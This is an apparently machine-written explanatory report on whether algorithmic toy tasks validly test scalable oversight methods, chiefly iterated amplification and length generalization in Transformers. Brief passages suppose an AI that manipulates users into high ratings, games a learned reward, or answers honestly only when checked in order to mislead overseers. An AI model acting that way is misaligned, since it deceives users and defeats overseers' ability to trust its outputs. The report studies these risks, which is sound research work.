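# Are algorithmic toy tasks valid proxies for testing scalable oversight methods?

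## What is being tested, and why use algorithmic toy tasks?

Scalable oversight methods are ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided. Several of the main proposals date from 2018, and the first experiments with one of them, iterated amplification, used small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. A short program can solve any of these problems exactly, which makes them convenient for testing but unlike the work the methods are meant for, where nobody can simply compute the right answer. So it isn't obvious what success or failure on the small problems shows about the real ones, and the answer depends a good deal on which property of a method a researcher wants to test.

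### Supervision without an answer key

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that turns an input (a picture, a question) into an output (a category, an answer). Training sets those numbers. In supervised learning, the simplest kind of training, engineers collect inputs paired with the right outputs, called labels. They run the network on each input, measure how far its output is from the label, and adjust every number slightly to shrink the gap. After enough adjustments, the network usually does well on new inputs that resemble the examples. Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a score, or reward, for whatever the network did.

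Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the training signal (the labels or scores a model learns from) can come from. Sometimes a program can supply it, as when it works out who won a game of Go. Often a person can, by labelling a photograph or judging how well a robot moved. For other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, neither can. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person cannot do them or take in enough of what is going on to judge whether a machine did them well. Economic growth over several years might eventually show whether a policy worked, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback.

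Engineers can still train on whatever signal they have, but a network rewarded for answers the supervisor likes gets better at producing such answers, whether or not they are correct. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that maximizes users' reported satisfaction and ends up manipulating them into giving high ratings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious version of this failure on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on approval in these tasks removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

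The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted a little, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. This report uses the second definition, under which more hours of human attention would not be enough. According to the 2026 paper, there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments and theory.

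In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) distinguish the problem of training a model to compute something people cannot compute from the problem of checking that a trained model does compute it. They think researchers have mostly worked on checking and largely ignored training. Iterated amplification is a proposed training method.

### How iterated amplification works

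Someone who cannot answer a hard question can often break it into easier ones whose answers help to answer the original. This is called decomposition. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

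The overseer is the person, program or weaker model that supplies the training signal. Christiano and colleagues write H for the overseer, X for the model in training, and Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H poses a fixed number k of subquestions, one at a time, and a copy of X answers each. H then decides on a final answer A. X is trained on the pair (Q, A) by ordinary supervised learning, with A treated as the correct answer.

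At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the questions that need none. X learns to copy H's answers to these. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those questions too. As this repeats, X can answer a wider range of questions.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe the loop more formally, under the method's other name (IDA for short). They sort tasks into levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each harder than the one before. People supply solutions to the tasks in T₀, and they demonstrate how to break a task at any level into tasks one level down. The model learns to imitate both. Two steps then alternate:

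- In the **amplification step**, the system solves a task from T<sub>n</sub> by splitting it into tasks from T<sub>n−1</sub>, calling the current model on each of those, and combining the results into a better answer than the model could give alone.
- In the **distillation step**, the model trains to give that combined answer directly, in a single call.

Multiplication is one of their examples. The product 8 × 17 splits into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, and 384 × 19 splits into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, which split again until only single digits and multiplications by ten remain. A computer could run the whole tree of subquestions for every question, but the tree grows fast. If every question splits into two, a question twenty levels up needs 2²⁰ calls (just over a million) at the bottom level alone. With distillation, it needs two calls to a model that already answers level-nineteen questions in a single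 call, plus the work of splitting the question and combining the answers.

X is trained without any signal of whether a final answer is right. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how the overseer splits questions and combines the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained in a similar loop, but there the rules of the game determined who won. Training also discards the tree and gives X only questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that X will generally not reach those answers the way the overseer does. If X has found its own way of answering, there is no particular reason to expect it to stay right where the overseer's procedure would be.

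*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, typically a person, decides between them.

### What toy tasks offer

An algorithmic toy task is a small, exactly defined problem whose correct answer a short program can compute. One example is the shortest-path problem, which is to find the fewest links one must follow to get from point x to point y, given N points and a list of one-way links between them. A textbook algorithm quickly computes the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, independently of the method under test.

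Knowing the true answers lets researchers compare training methods as well as mark the model's work. They can train one network by amplification, hiding the true answers from it, train an identical network on those answers, and measure how much worse the first one performs. OpenAI says the tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know", so the experiment simulates an overseer who can put the pieces of a solution together but can't produce the whole solution alone.

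In an algorithmic toy task, a single number can measure difficulty. Christiano and colleagues ran each of their tasks at sizes from N = 8 to N = 64, so a harder task meant one with a larger N. With essay questions or medical advice, two researchers could disagree at length about which of two problems is harder.

Some algorithmic tasks can also be decomposed exactly. For example, in simplified form, the distance from x to y is one link plus the distance to y from the next point on the shortest path. Because the rule is exact, a program can replace the human overseer and apply it without fatigue or inconsistency. If training then goes wrong, researchers can rule out bad advice from the overseer and look for the fault in the learning.

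Algorithmic toy tasks are also cheaper to run than experiments that pay people to decompose questions for weeks. OpenAI also says that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype and that real human overseers would have added complications.

The tasks that motivated the work have none of these features. Designing a transit system comes with no answer key and no N, and nobody knows an exact rule for splitting it up. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that tasks requiring scalable oversight are by definition ones people struggle to evaluate, so it is hard to verify that a method succeeded on them.

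Toy tasks share this problem with every experiment that measures whether oversight worked. Such an experiment needs a source of truth besides the oversight, so it has to use a task for which the oversight is, strictly speaking, dispensable. Bowman and colleagues met the same problem with language models, on which oversight techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome". Bowkis and colleagues care about work that is among the hardest to check, but they still say that most of the research they propose requires a stand-in task with known ground truth. They suggest finished research that a model has not yet seen, or tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot (the idea behind "sandwiching" experiments). Researchers can choose how closely the stand-in resembles the work they care about, and toy tasks resemble it about as little as any stand-in does.

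### Valid for which claim?

Whether toy tasks are "valid" depends on what people conclude from the results. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) takes this view from the psychologist Samuel Messick, whose theory of testing emphasizes validating the conclusions people draw from a score rather than the test itself. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same standard to AI. Detecting a particular eye disease from retinal photographs is a clear enough target for a test to be valid. But general suitability for a job is a different target from competence at a defined task like that, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other. Even perfectly accurate data can be used to support the wrong conclusion. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes measurements that fail because people collected them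 for one purpose and then used them as evidence for a different claim.

A valid proxy, then, is a test whose outcome shifts, in a known direction, how likely a stated claim about the real task is to be true. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

odds of the claim after the test = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

If methods that would work on real questions and methods that would not are equally likely to pass a toy test, the test provides no evidence about whether a method would work, however carefully it is run. Passing and failing can also carry very different weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method that would work on real questions passes 95% of the time and one that would not passes 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method would work by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which is hardly worth reporting. A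 failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, cutting them to a quarter.

Failures also need careful interpretation. Evans and colleagues point out that a small standard network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call, even when it trains on the true products. If amplification failed on that task with that network, the network would be the cause, and researchers could find this out by training the same network on true labels for comparison.

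### Six claims

"Iterated amplification works" combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. A toy experiment might be good evidence for one and no evidence for another, so it helps to number them.

1. **Training is stable without outside labels.** The model learns from answers that earlier versions of itself helped to produce, and those answers keep changing as it changes. Such a loop could settle on good answers, drift, or reinforce its own mistakes. The 2018 experiments addressed this claim most directly.

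2. **Decompositions can be learned from far fewer examples than answers.** An overseer's time is expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second network, H′, to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines subanswers, and H′ then produces most of the training data. The saving is real only if this imitation takes much less data than learning the whole task would. They expect it to, on the grounds that decomposing a task is strictly easier than solving it without help.

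3. **The trained model works beyond the sizes it was supervised on.** A network that has trained on graphs of up to 32 points may or may not cope with 64. It isn't obvious that iterated amplification depends on this, since each round manufactures labels for somewhat harder questions, and the point needs an argument of its own.

4. **Errors do not grow from level to level.** Each level's answers become ingredients of the next level's labels. If a model is right 99% of the time and a harder question needs two of its answers, both will be right about 98% of the time (assuming independent errors), and there may be many levels to go. Evans and colleagues promise success at every level only "if supervised training works perfectly at each iteration", and they add that perfect distillation is unlikely.

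5. **People can decompose the questions that matter.** Evans and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Christiano and colleagues set the bar lower than one might expect: the split needn't be efficient, and the subanswers only have to help at all. They also say plainly that their experiments shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, because a hand-written program did the decomposing. For Bowkis and colleagues, decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, and how far that holds for the research they have in mind is an open question.

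6. **The method withstands a model that answers strategically.** Bowman and colleagues want oversight to keep working where models are "acting intentionally to mislead us". A model with an aim of its own could answer honestly whenever the overseer was able to check and shade its answers elsewhere, so its errors would fall exactly where they did the most damage. That is a different matter from the scattered slips of a half-trained network. A small network that trains only to compute distances in a graph has no aim that a wrong distance would serve, so an ordinary toy experiment never puts the method under this kind of pressure unless the experimenters build an adversary into it.

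## What did the first amplification experiments do and find?

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic toy tasks, using a short program in place of the human overseer. For each task, they trained one network by amplification and another on the true answers. The amplified network came close to the other's accuracy but needed somewhat more training. When Evans and colleagues reviewed the method in July 2019, no other paper had implemented it.

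### Four processes at once

Every question comes with a context, which is a set of facts such as the full list of links in a network. X, the model in training, reads the whole context, but the overseer H never does, because the researchers want the method to work on material too large for one person to take in. H can ask "primitive questions" about single facts, such as whether a link runs from one point to another, and always gets the correct answer immediately. H sends any larger question to X.

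Four processes run in parallel:

1. **Recording H.** The system draws a question Q, and H answers it with X's help. The system saves a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q<sub>k</sub>, A<sub>k</sub>, A), which holds each subquestion, each reply and H's final answer.
2. **Training H′.** H′, the network that imitates the overseer, trains on the transcripts to predict which subquestion H asked next and what H finally answered.
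3. **Generating answers.** The system draws many more questions, and H′ answers them in H's place, again with X's help. This time the system keeps only the question and the final answer.
4. **Training X.** X trains on those pairs by supervised learning.

H′ had to keep training alongside X because it had to predict, among other things, how H would react to X's replies, which changed as X learned. Early in training, those replies were mostly nonsense. H answered "?" when the replies contradicted each other or did not determine an answer.

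X has a related problem, since its labels come partly from itself and keep changing. To steady them, Christiano and colleagues generated the answers using X's adjustable numbers averaged over about 1,000 batches, instead of its latest ones. (A batch is the group of examples a network processes between one adjustment and the next.) Their early experiments suggested that this made training more stable without slowing learning much.

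Both networks are small Transformers, the design behind today's language models. X processes the context with six layers and answers questions with three more. Processing each context only once for many questions made training about ten times faster.

### The five tasks

In each task, N sets the size of the context.

| Task | Context | Question | Facts H can look up | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
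| Permutation powering | A permutation σ, which sends each of N items to an item, no two to the same one | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? (k from 2 to 63) | Where one application sends x | Apply σ half of k times (rounded down), then the same number of times again; if k is odd, apply it once more |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | The definition of x; the value of f(a, b) | Look up x's definition; if it is f(y, z), find the values of y and z, then look up f for them |
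| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits, with N non-zero values | What is the sum of f over all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | The value of f for one string | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two sums |
| Shortest path | N points and 2N one-way links | How far is it from x to y? What is the first point on the way? | A random neighbour of x; whether a link runs from x to y | Find the first point z on the way, find the distance from z to y, and add one |
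| Union find | N points in √N separate trees, with one labelled point in each tree | Which label belongs to x's tree? Which point lies on the path from x to the label? How far away is the label? | A random neighbour of x; whether x and y are connected; x's label, if it has one | Find a point on the path from x to the labelled point, then ask for the label of that point's tree |

The last two decompositions are simplified here, as they are in the paper's own overview.

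### One question by hand

Permutation powering is the easiest to follow. Take N = 8 and let σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1. (The other three items, 3, 5 and 6, form a loop of their own.) The question is where item 1 ends up after thirteen applications, written σ<sup>13</sup>(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, the rule gives

σ<sup>13</sup>(x) = σ(σ<sup>6</sup>(σ<sup>6</sup>(x))).

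H asks X for σ<sup>6</sup>(1), and a well-trained X returns 4. H then asks X for σ<sup>6</sup>(4), and X returns 7. The last step is a single application, so H looks up σ(7), which is 2. The system stores "σ<sup>13</sup>(1)" with the answer 2 as a training example for X.

H stops there and never checks how X got σ<sup>6</sup>. X learns sixth powers from other questions in the pool, which H splits in the same way:

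| Question | Calls to X | Facts looked up |
|---|---|---|
| σ<sup>13</sup>(1) = 2 | σ<sup>6</sup>(1) = 4, then σ<sup>6</sup>(4) = 7 | σ(7) = 2 |
| σ<sup>6</sup>(1) = 4 | σ<sup>3</sup>(1) = 2, then σ<sup>3</sup>(2) = 4 | none |
| σ<sup>3</sup>(1) = 2 | none | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 7, σ(7) = 2 |

Computing cubes doesn't require X, so their labels are right as soon as H′ can follow the rule. The labels for sixth powers depend entirely on X's cubes. If X wrongly answered 8 to the first question about σ<sup>6</sup>, H would continue from 8 and store a wrong answer, because the rule has no step for catching the mistake.

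Without X, H would also have to break up the sixth powers and the cubes, and would make thirteen lookups in all. The trained X has to answer in one call.

To generate each question, the researchers first chose how many binary digits k should have, from two to six with equal probability, and then filled in the digits at random. This made one question in five a square or a cube. If they had drawn k evenly from 2 to 63, only two questions in 62, about 3%, would have been squares or cubes, and X would have had little training on these simplest cases.

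### Shortest path is less tidy

To find the distance from x to y, H checks whether a link joins them directly. If one does, the answer is 1. Otherwise, H asks X for the first point z on the way to y and checks that a link runs from x to z. If there is no such link, H answers "?". If there is, H asks X for the distance from z to y and adds 1.

To find that first point, H asks X the very question it is trying to answer. It then gets a rival candidate, either by asking X again or by taking a random neighbour of x, and checks that both candidates are neighbours of x. If only one is, H returns that one, and if neither is, it returns a random neighbour. If both are, it asks X how far each of them is from the destination and returns the nearer. (The paper's appendix says "from z" at this point, where z is one of the two candidates, but the comparison only makes sense with the destination y.)

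This rule tries to improve X's current guess, whereas the permutation rule splits a question into smaller ones. Evans and colleagues explain the task with a textbook recursion that takes the minimum over all the neighbours of a point. The 2018 version, which they note is slightly more complicated, compares only two candidates at a time. X's distances depend on its choices of first point, and those choices depend on its distances, so training could more easily cycle without converging here than in permutation powering. Training worked anyway, which is, if anything, better evidence of stability than success on permutation powering.

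### Sizes, curriculum and test set

Training started at N = 8. Whenever X reached 85% accuracy on its current training pairs, N went up by one, to a maximum of 64. Half the contexts had the current top size, and the rest were smaller so that X kept practising on those sizes. Christiano and colleagues say this curriculum has nothing to do with amplification, because supervised learning also needed one to learn these tasks in a reasonable time.

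The 85% measures agreement with the answers that H′ and X produced together, which may be wrong. The curriculum therefore works without known correct answers, as it would have to in real use. The researchers excluded "?" from the count because a model can learn to predict "?" without learning the task.

A larger N allows longer chains of subquestions in only some tasks, such as sequential assignments, where N adds more definitions. In permutation powering and wildcard search, a larger N makes the context bigger but does not deepen the decomposition. The exponent k in permutation powering stays below 64 whatever the size of the permutation, and a pattern in wildcard search never has more than six stars.

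For the main comparison, Christiano and colleagues tested on examples kept out of training. A third of these examples had size 8, a third had size 64, and the rest were spread evenly over the sizes between. They report that the curves look essentially the same, with similar maximum accuracies, when they test only on the hardest size reached so far.

### What they found

The paper presents its main result as a pair of learning curves for each of five tasks. On all five, amplification ended close to supervised learning, with "at worst a modest slowdown" in the number of training steps. OpenAI describes the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, not beating it. Amplification is meant for tasks without an answer key, so it doesn't need to outperform supervised learning on tasks that have one.

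Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one label required between three and ten calls to both X and H′, but the system trained on each finished pair about ten times before discarding it, so making the labels took about as much computation as training on them. The two jobs ran in parallel, so the elapsed time was the same.

The difference in supervision was much larger. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The overseer program, by contrast, had to answer this many queries over a whole training run:

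| Task | Queries to the overseer H |
|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | 10,000 |
| Union find | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 24,000 |

Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million, that is more than 400 labelled examples for every query in shortest path, and more than 1,600 in sequential assignments. The saving is in what the overseer has to supply. X itself did not learn from less data, and still trained for between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with 64 or 128 questions per context by the end.

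Another figure in the paper plots accuracy on permutation powering during training, with questions separated by depth, from squares and cubes up to powers between 32 and 63. Each depth has one curve for X alone and another for H′ and X together. On squares and cubes, the combined system quickly reaches 100% because it needs only lookups, and X scores slightly lower. At the next depth, the combined system is right only when X gets several easier questions right, so it scores slightly lower than X does at the previous depth. X, which imitates the combined system, scores lower still. This pattern continues up to the highest powers.

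Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target. The order of the curves is what one would expect if X learned the high powers by building on the low ones, evidence that final accuracies alone could not provide. The curves are sawtoothed because the figure tracks the hardest size reached so far, and accuracy drops each time the curriculum moves to a harder size.

### What they simplified

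The paper lists four simplifications, the first of which is that a program took the human's place. The program split every question by an exact rule, so the experiments don't show whether a network could learn the messier decompositions that people would produce.

The problems also had answers that could be computed, unlike the tasks that motivated the work. The third simplification was that X learned by copying the combined system's answers. For many important applications, the researchers expect instead to use the combined system to learn a reward function that scores X's attempts, and then to train X for a high score. That could fail in ways copying does not. A model trained this way may find answers that score well without being good, and none of the five experiments could have revealed this problem.

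The last simplification concerns the pool of questions, which has to cover the questions people care about and everything H might ask along the way. The pool also affects how X divides its limited capacity among these questions. For permutation powering, drawing k sensibly was enough. In a realistic setting, the designers might start with interesting questions and would then have to work out what subquestions those lead to.

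Evans and colleagues point out that the experiments were also limited because Christiano and colleagues trained a new model for each task, and each model only broke a problem into smaller instances of the same problem. A question like how to defend a computer network breaks into subquestions of quite different kinds, and one model would have to answer them all.

Christiano and colleagues left removing their simplifications to future work, and little of that work has appeared. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the techniques proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The closest successor is probably *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which builds labels for harder problems from a model's own answers to easier ones, first on three algorithmic tasks and then on short command-line programs and multi-step factual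 questions. The researchers supply the decompositions themselves, so no model has to learn how an overseer splits questions.

### Which of the six claims the experiment touched

The results bear most directly on claim 1, that training is stable without outside labels. On five tasks, X learned from answers it had helped to produce, and its answers did not drift away from the correct ones. A network trained on true answers made nearly as many mistakes as X did at the end of training, so X's way of learning seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

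But the training loop relied on lookups and a program rule that were always correct. In permutation powering, only the correct set of answers is consistent with both, so a model that agrees with its own amplified version on every question must be right. If the overseer sometimes combined answers badly, training could converge just as smoothly on wrong answers. The experiment supports claim 1 for an overseer who makes no mistakes, but leaves open whether it holds for one who does.

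The results also support claim 2, that decompositions take far fewer examples to learn than answers do, though the choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. H′ never sees the whole context, and the rule for splitting σ<sup>13</sup> is the same for 8 items as for 64, so H′ only has to imitate a few lines of program while X has to handle increasingly large inputs. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries, and perhaps a high-quality language model just to imitate the overseer. They expect decompositions to still take fewer examples to learn than answers, which seems plausible, but the ratio of several hundred to one on these tasks can't be used to predict the ratio on others.

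The evidence on claim 4, about errors growing from level to level, is thinner. The permutation figure shows small losses at each depth with a perfect rule for combining answers, but it covers only five depths.

The experiment could not test claims 5 and 6, because no person decomposed anything and no model had a reason to mislead. Claim 3 is that the trained model works beyond the sizes it was supervised on. The researchers could have tested this by adding larger graphs or longer lists of definitions, but they drew every test context from the range of sizes used in training, 8 to 64. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about inputs larger than 64.

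## When do neural networks apply an algorithm to larger inputs than they were trained on?

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer or larger than any seen in training. For years, researchers have tested for it by training networks on short inputs and checking their answers on longer ones.

Someone who adds column by column, carrying digits, can add forty-digit numbers as well as ten-digit ones. A network may instead have learned a shortcut, a rule that fits the training data but isn't the intended procedure and fails when the data change. Testing on inputs of the training sizes may not reveal the shortcut, but testing on longer ones often does.

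Most of the experiments below train a small Transformer from scratch on questions and correct answers, with no overseer and no decomposition, so they correspond to the supervised half of Christiano and colleagues' 2018 comparison. These networks still work well past the training length on some tasks but fail soon after it on others, and theorists have become fairly good at telling the two kinds of task apart.

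### Early failures

*Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) trained language models to add and subtract numbers written in different notations. The models failed to learn five-digit addition when the input split numbers into chunks such as "32", and they struggled when it split them into single digits. With place-value markers, so that 32 became "3 10e1 2", they learned to add and subtract numbers of up to 60 digits. But no model, whatever its size or amount of training data, learned an addition rule that was independent of the length of the numbers it had trained on.

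*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites several results from that work. Models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones, and past a certain point, more training examples made little difference.

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used two other tasks. One was parity, which means determining whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. A person can solve it at any length by reading from left to right and flipping the answer at every 1. The other used short Python programs that set variables to true or false, often by combining earlier variables. The researchers fine-tuned language models of very different sizes on short examples, and all of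 them failed on longer ones in the same way.

The variable task closely resembles the sequential assignments in the 2018 experiments, where the network also had to trace a value through a chain of definitions. The comparison is loose because the networks and formats differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 2018 networks would have handled much longer chains than those they were trained on.

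*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) conjectures that a Transformer will extend a task to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations imitate what the layers of a Transformer can compute. According to the summary of the results in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024), Transformers extended counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a string without repeated symbols, but not addition, parity or copying in general.

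A small change to a copying task, such as allowing repeated symbols, can matter a lot. One way to copy a string is to take the last symbol written, find it in the original, and write the symbol that follows. This works at any length if no symbol repeats, but if the symbol occurs five times, the rule doesn't determine which occurrence to use.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to change how they presented addition and parity, which produced the first strong length generalization on either task from Transformers trained from scratch. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) acknowledges in its appendix that short programs have some bearing on learning, but argues that the existence of a short program needn't make a task easy to learn, because a large, untrained Transformer mixes many computations chaotically.

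### Changing the input, the network or the training

A Transformer needs some way of telling where each symbol stands in the string. Engineers usually supply this through a position encoding, a set of numbers that marks each place or the distance between two places. A network that has trained on 20 symbols meets unfamiliar positions or distances when it gets 40, so researchers have put a lot of work into better encodings. Lee (2025), in *Position as Probability*, compares several attempts and adds one:

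| Change | Task | Result, counting only completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding at all | Copying, reversing | Better than standard encodings on longer inputs, but still very limited |
| Hints in the input that mark which symbols correspond | Copying, reversing, sorting | About 100% at twice the training length, 0% by four times |
| The same position label for digits that belong together | Addition | About 95% at five times the training length |
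| Lookup of earlier matching passages | Copying | 95% at 1,000 symbols after training on 50, but fails when passages repeat |
| Lee's encoding, which tracks a probability for each possible position | Addition with written steps | Extends from 10 digits to over 30 |

Several of these methods give the network part of the solution. The hard part of addition is knowing which digits to line up, and the position labels supply that. Lee objects that such hints need designing by hand and that performance collapses when the pattern they mark changes. A supervisor who didn't already know how to solve the task could not write the hints. Networks can also depend heavily on them. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), a network was trained on parity with written steps at lengths 10 to 40 and tested at lengths up to 200. It did much worse when its special scheme for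 labelling positions was replaced.

The order of the digits also matters. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that a small network did poorly on three-digit addition in ordinary notation, even with many examples, but learned it perfectly from about 2,500 examples when the answer's digits were reversed. The leftmost digit of a sum can depend on carries from every other column, so a network that writes it first has to work out the whole sum at once. If it starts from the units, it needs only one column and a carry at a time. But a format that helps a network learn a task doesn't necessarily help it handle longer inputs. Lee reports that a network from this work that had mastered seven-digit addition with written steps scored 0% on eight digits.

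Researchers have also changed the network itself. The looped Transformer of Fan and colleagues runs the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for longer problems. It adds binary numbers perfectly without writing out steps, but Lee points out that its accuracy drops to zero unless it runs for exactly the right number of rounds. Ordinary Transformers still struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers without hints, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026).

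At the far end are networks whose design already contains most of the procedure. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a Transformer with only 280 learnable numbers, in which one pass simplifies a logical expression by one level. After training on expressions one and two levels deep, it evaluates expressions of any length perfectly. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, cite a similar result for shortest paths, where a network designed for graphs learned a textbook algorithm that works for paths of any length. So networks can learn exact rules from small examples. These designs suit the algorithm unusually well, though, and choosing such a design takes some knowledge of what the algorithm looks like. (Recursive models, which solve each subproblem in a fresh context, are a more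 general attempt to build in structure.)

### Borrowing length from a related task

Another approach adds training tasks without changing the network's design. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one network on two or three tasks at once, with short examples of the main task and longer examples of the others. They then tested whether the network could also do the main task at the longer length.

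| Main task (maximum training length) | Related task (maximum training length) |
|---|---|
| Addition with reversed digits (16 digits) | Addition without carrying, and marking where carries occur (32) |
| Addition with reversed digits (16 digits) | Subtraction with reversed digits (32) |
| Addition with reversed digits (8 digits) | Multiplication with written steps (16) |
| Copying a string (16 characters) | Recalling what followed a given passage (32) |
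| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case (16 characters) | Reversing alone, and switching case alone (32) |
| Tracing a search through a maze, including dead ends (32 points) | Giving the shortest path through a maze (64) |

The networks had six layers, and the researchers trained each combination from five random starting points. Each test used 1,024 questions, and an answer counted only if every symbol was right. Networks trained on the main task alone failed on inputs slightly longer than those they had trained on, but networks also trained on the related tasks often succeeded on inputs up to the length used in those tasks. The two maze tasks helped each other, so training on long search traces also helped with finding shortest paths.

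To test whether any long inputs would help, Cai and colleagues paired addition with a task in the same format that only required copying the first number. The benefit disappeared with this pairing, and in another test it shrank when they removed one of two related tasks. In a separate experiment, they varied both training lengths from 4 to 256, and transfer was strongest when neither length was more than about twice the other.

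The effect is unreliable. Some starting points produced it and others didn't, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits swung up and down during training. Accuracy stayed low above 32 digits, which neither task had covered, so the related task raised the network's limit without removing it. The effect is of some use to a supervisor who can check long examples of a related task but not of the main one. It helps little with inputs beyond anything the supervisor can check.

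Earlier training on ordinary text also helped. Cai and colleagues further trained versions of SmolLM, a small language model, from different points in its original training on reversed addition and mazes. The later the version, the larger the inputs it could handle on both tasks, even though the model had scored almost zero on reversed addition before the further training. Experiments that start from untrained networks may therefore understate what pretrained models can do. Cai and colleagues warn that all their tasks have a clear length and a fixed path to the answer, and that transfer may not occur on tasks that combine several skills or require abstract problem-solving.

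### A language for rules that extend

Having a short RASP-L program was a useful criterion but too loose for proofs. C-RASP ("counting RASP") is a more exact language. A C-RASP program goes through a string and checks at each position whether certain statements are true. A statement can test which symbol is there. It can also count the positions so far at which another statement was true, add or subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. Programs can combine statements using "and" and "not".

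Yang and colleagues give an example that recognizes balanced brackets with at most four pairs nested inside one another:

1. *Lower*: opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far ≥ 0.
2. *Upper*: opening brackets so far − closing brackets so far ≤ 4.
3. *Bounded*: *lower* and *upper* are both true.
4. *Always bounded*: *bounded* has been true at every position so far.
5. *Balanced*: opening brackets so far = closing brackets so far.
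6. Accept the string if *always bounded* and *balanced* are both true at its last position.

On `(())()`, the difference between opening and closing brackets runs 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. It stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0, so the program accepts the string. On `())(`, it runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The totals match at the end, but the third bracket has nothing to close, so the program rejects the string. The same six lines work on strings of any length.

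The depth of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another. Line 4 is a count because it checks that the number of positions where *bounded* was false is zero. *Bounded* also depends on counts of brackets, so the program has depth two. Depth corresponds roughly to the number of layers a Transformer needs.

Parity has no C-RASP program. Comparing a count with fixed numbers can show whether it is above 10 or equal to 12, but no fixed list of such comparisons can show whether a count of any size is even.

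Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a formal version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. If a C-RASP program solves a task, the learner will get the task right at every length once its training inputs are long enough. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), the guarantee covers Transformers with no position encoding or with one that gives each position its own label, and it assumes a learning procedure that settles on the same algorithm as training lengths increase. Many current models instead use rotary encoding, which represents distances between positions, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to settle on the same algorithm.

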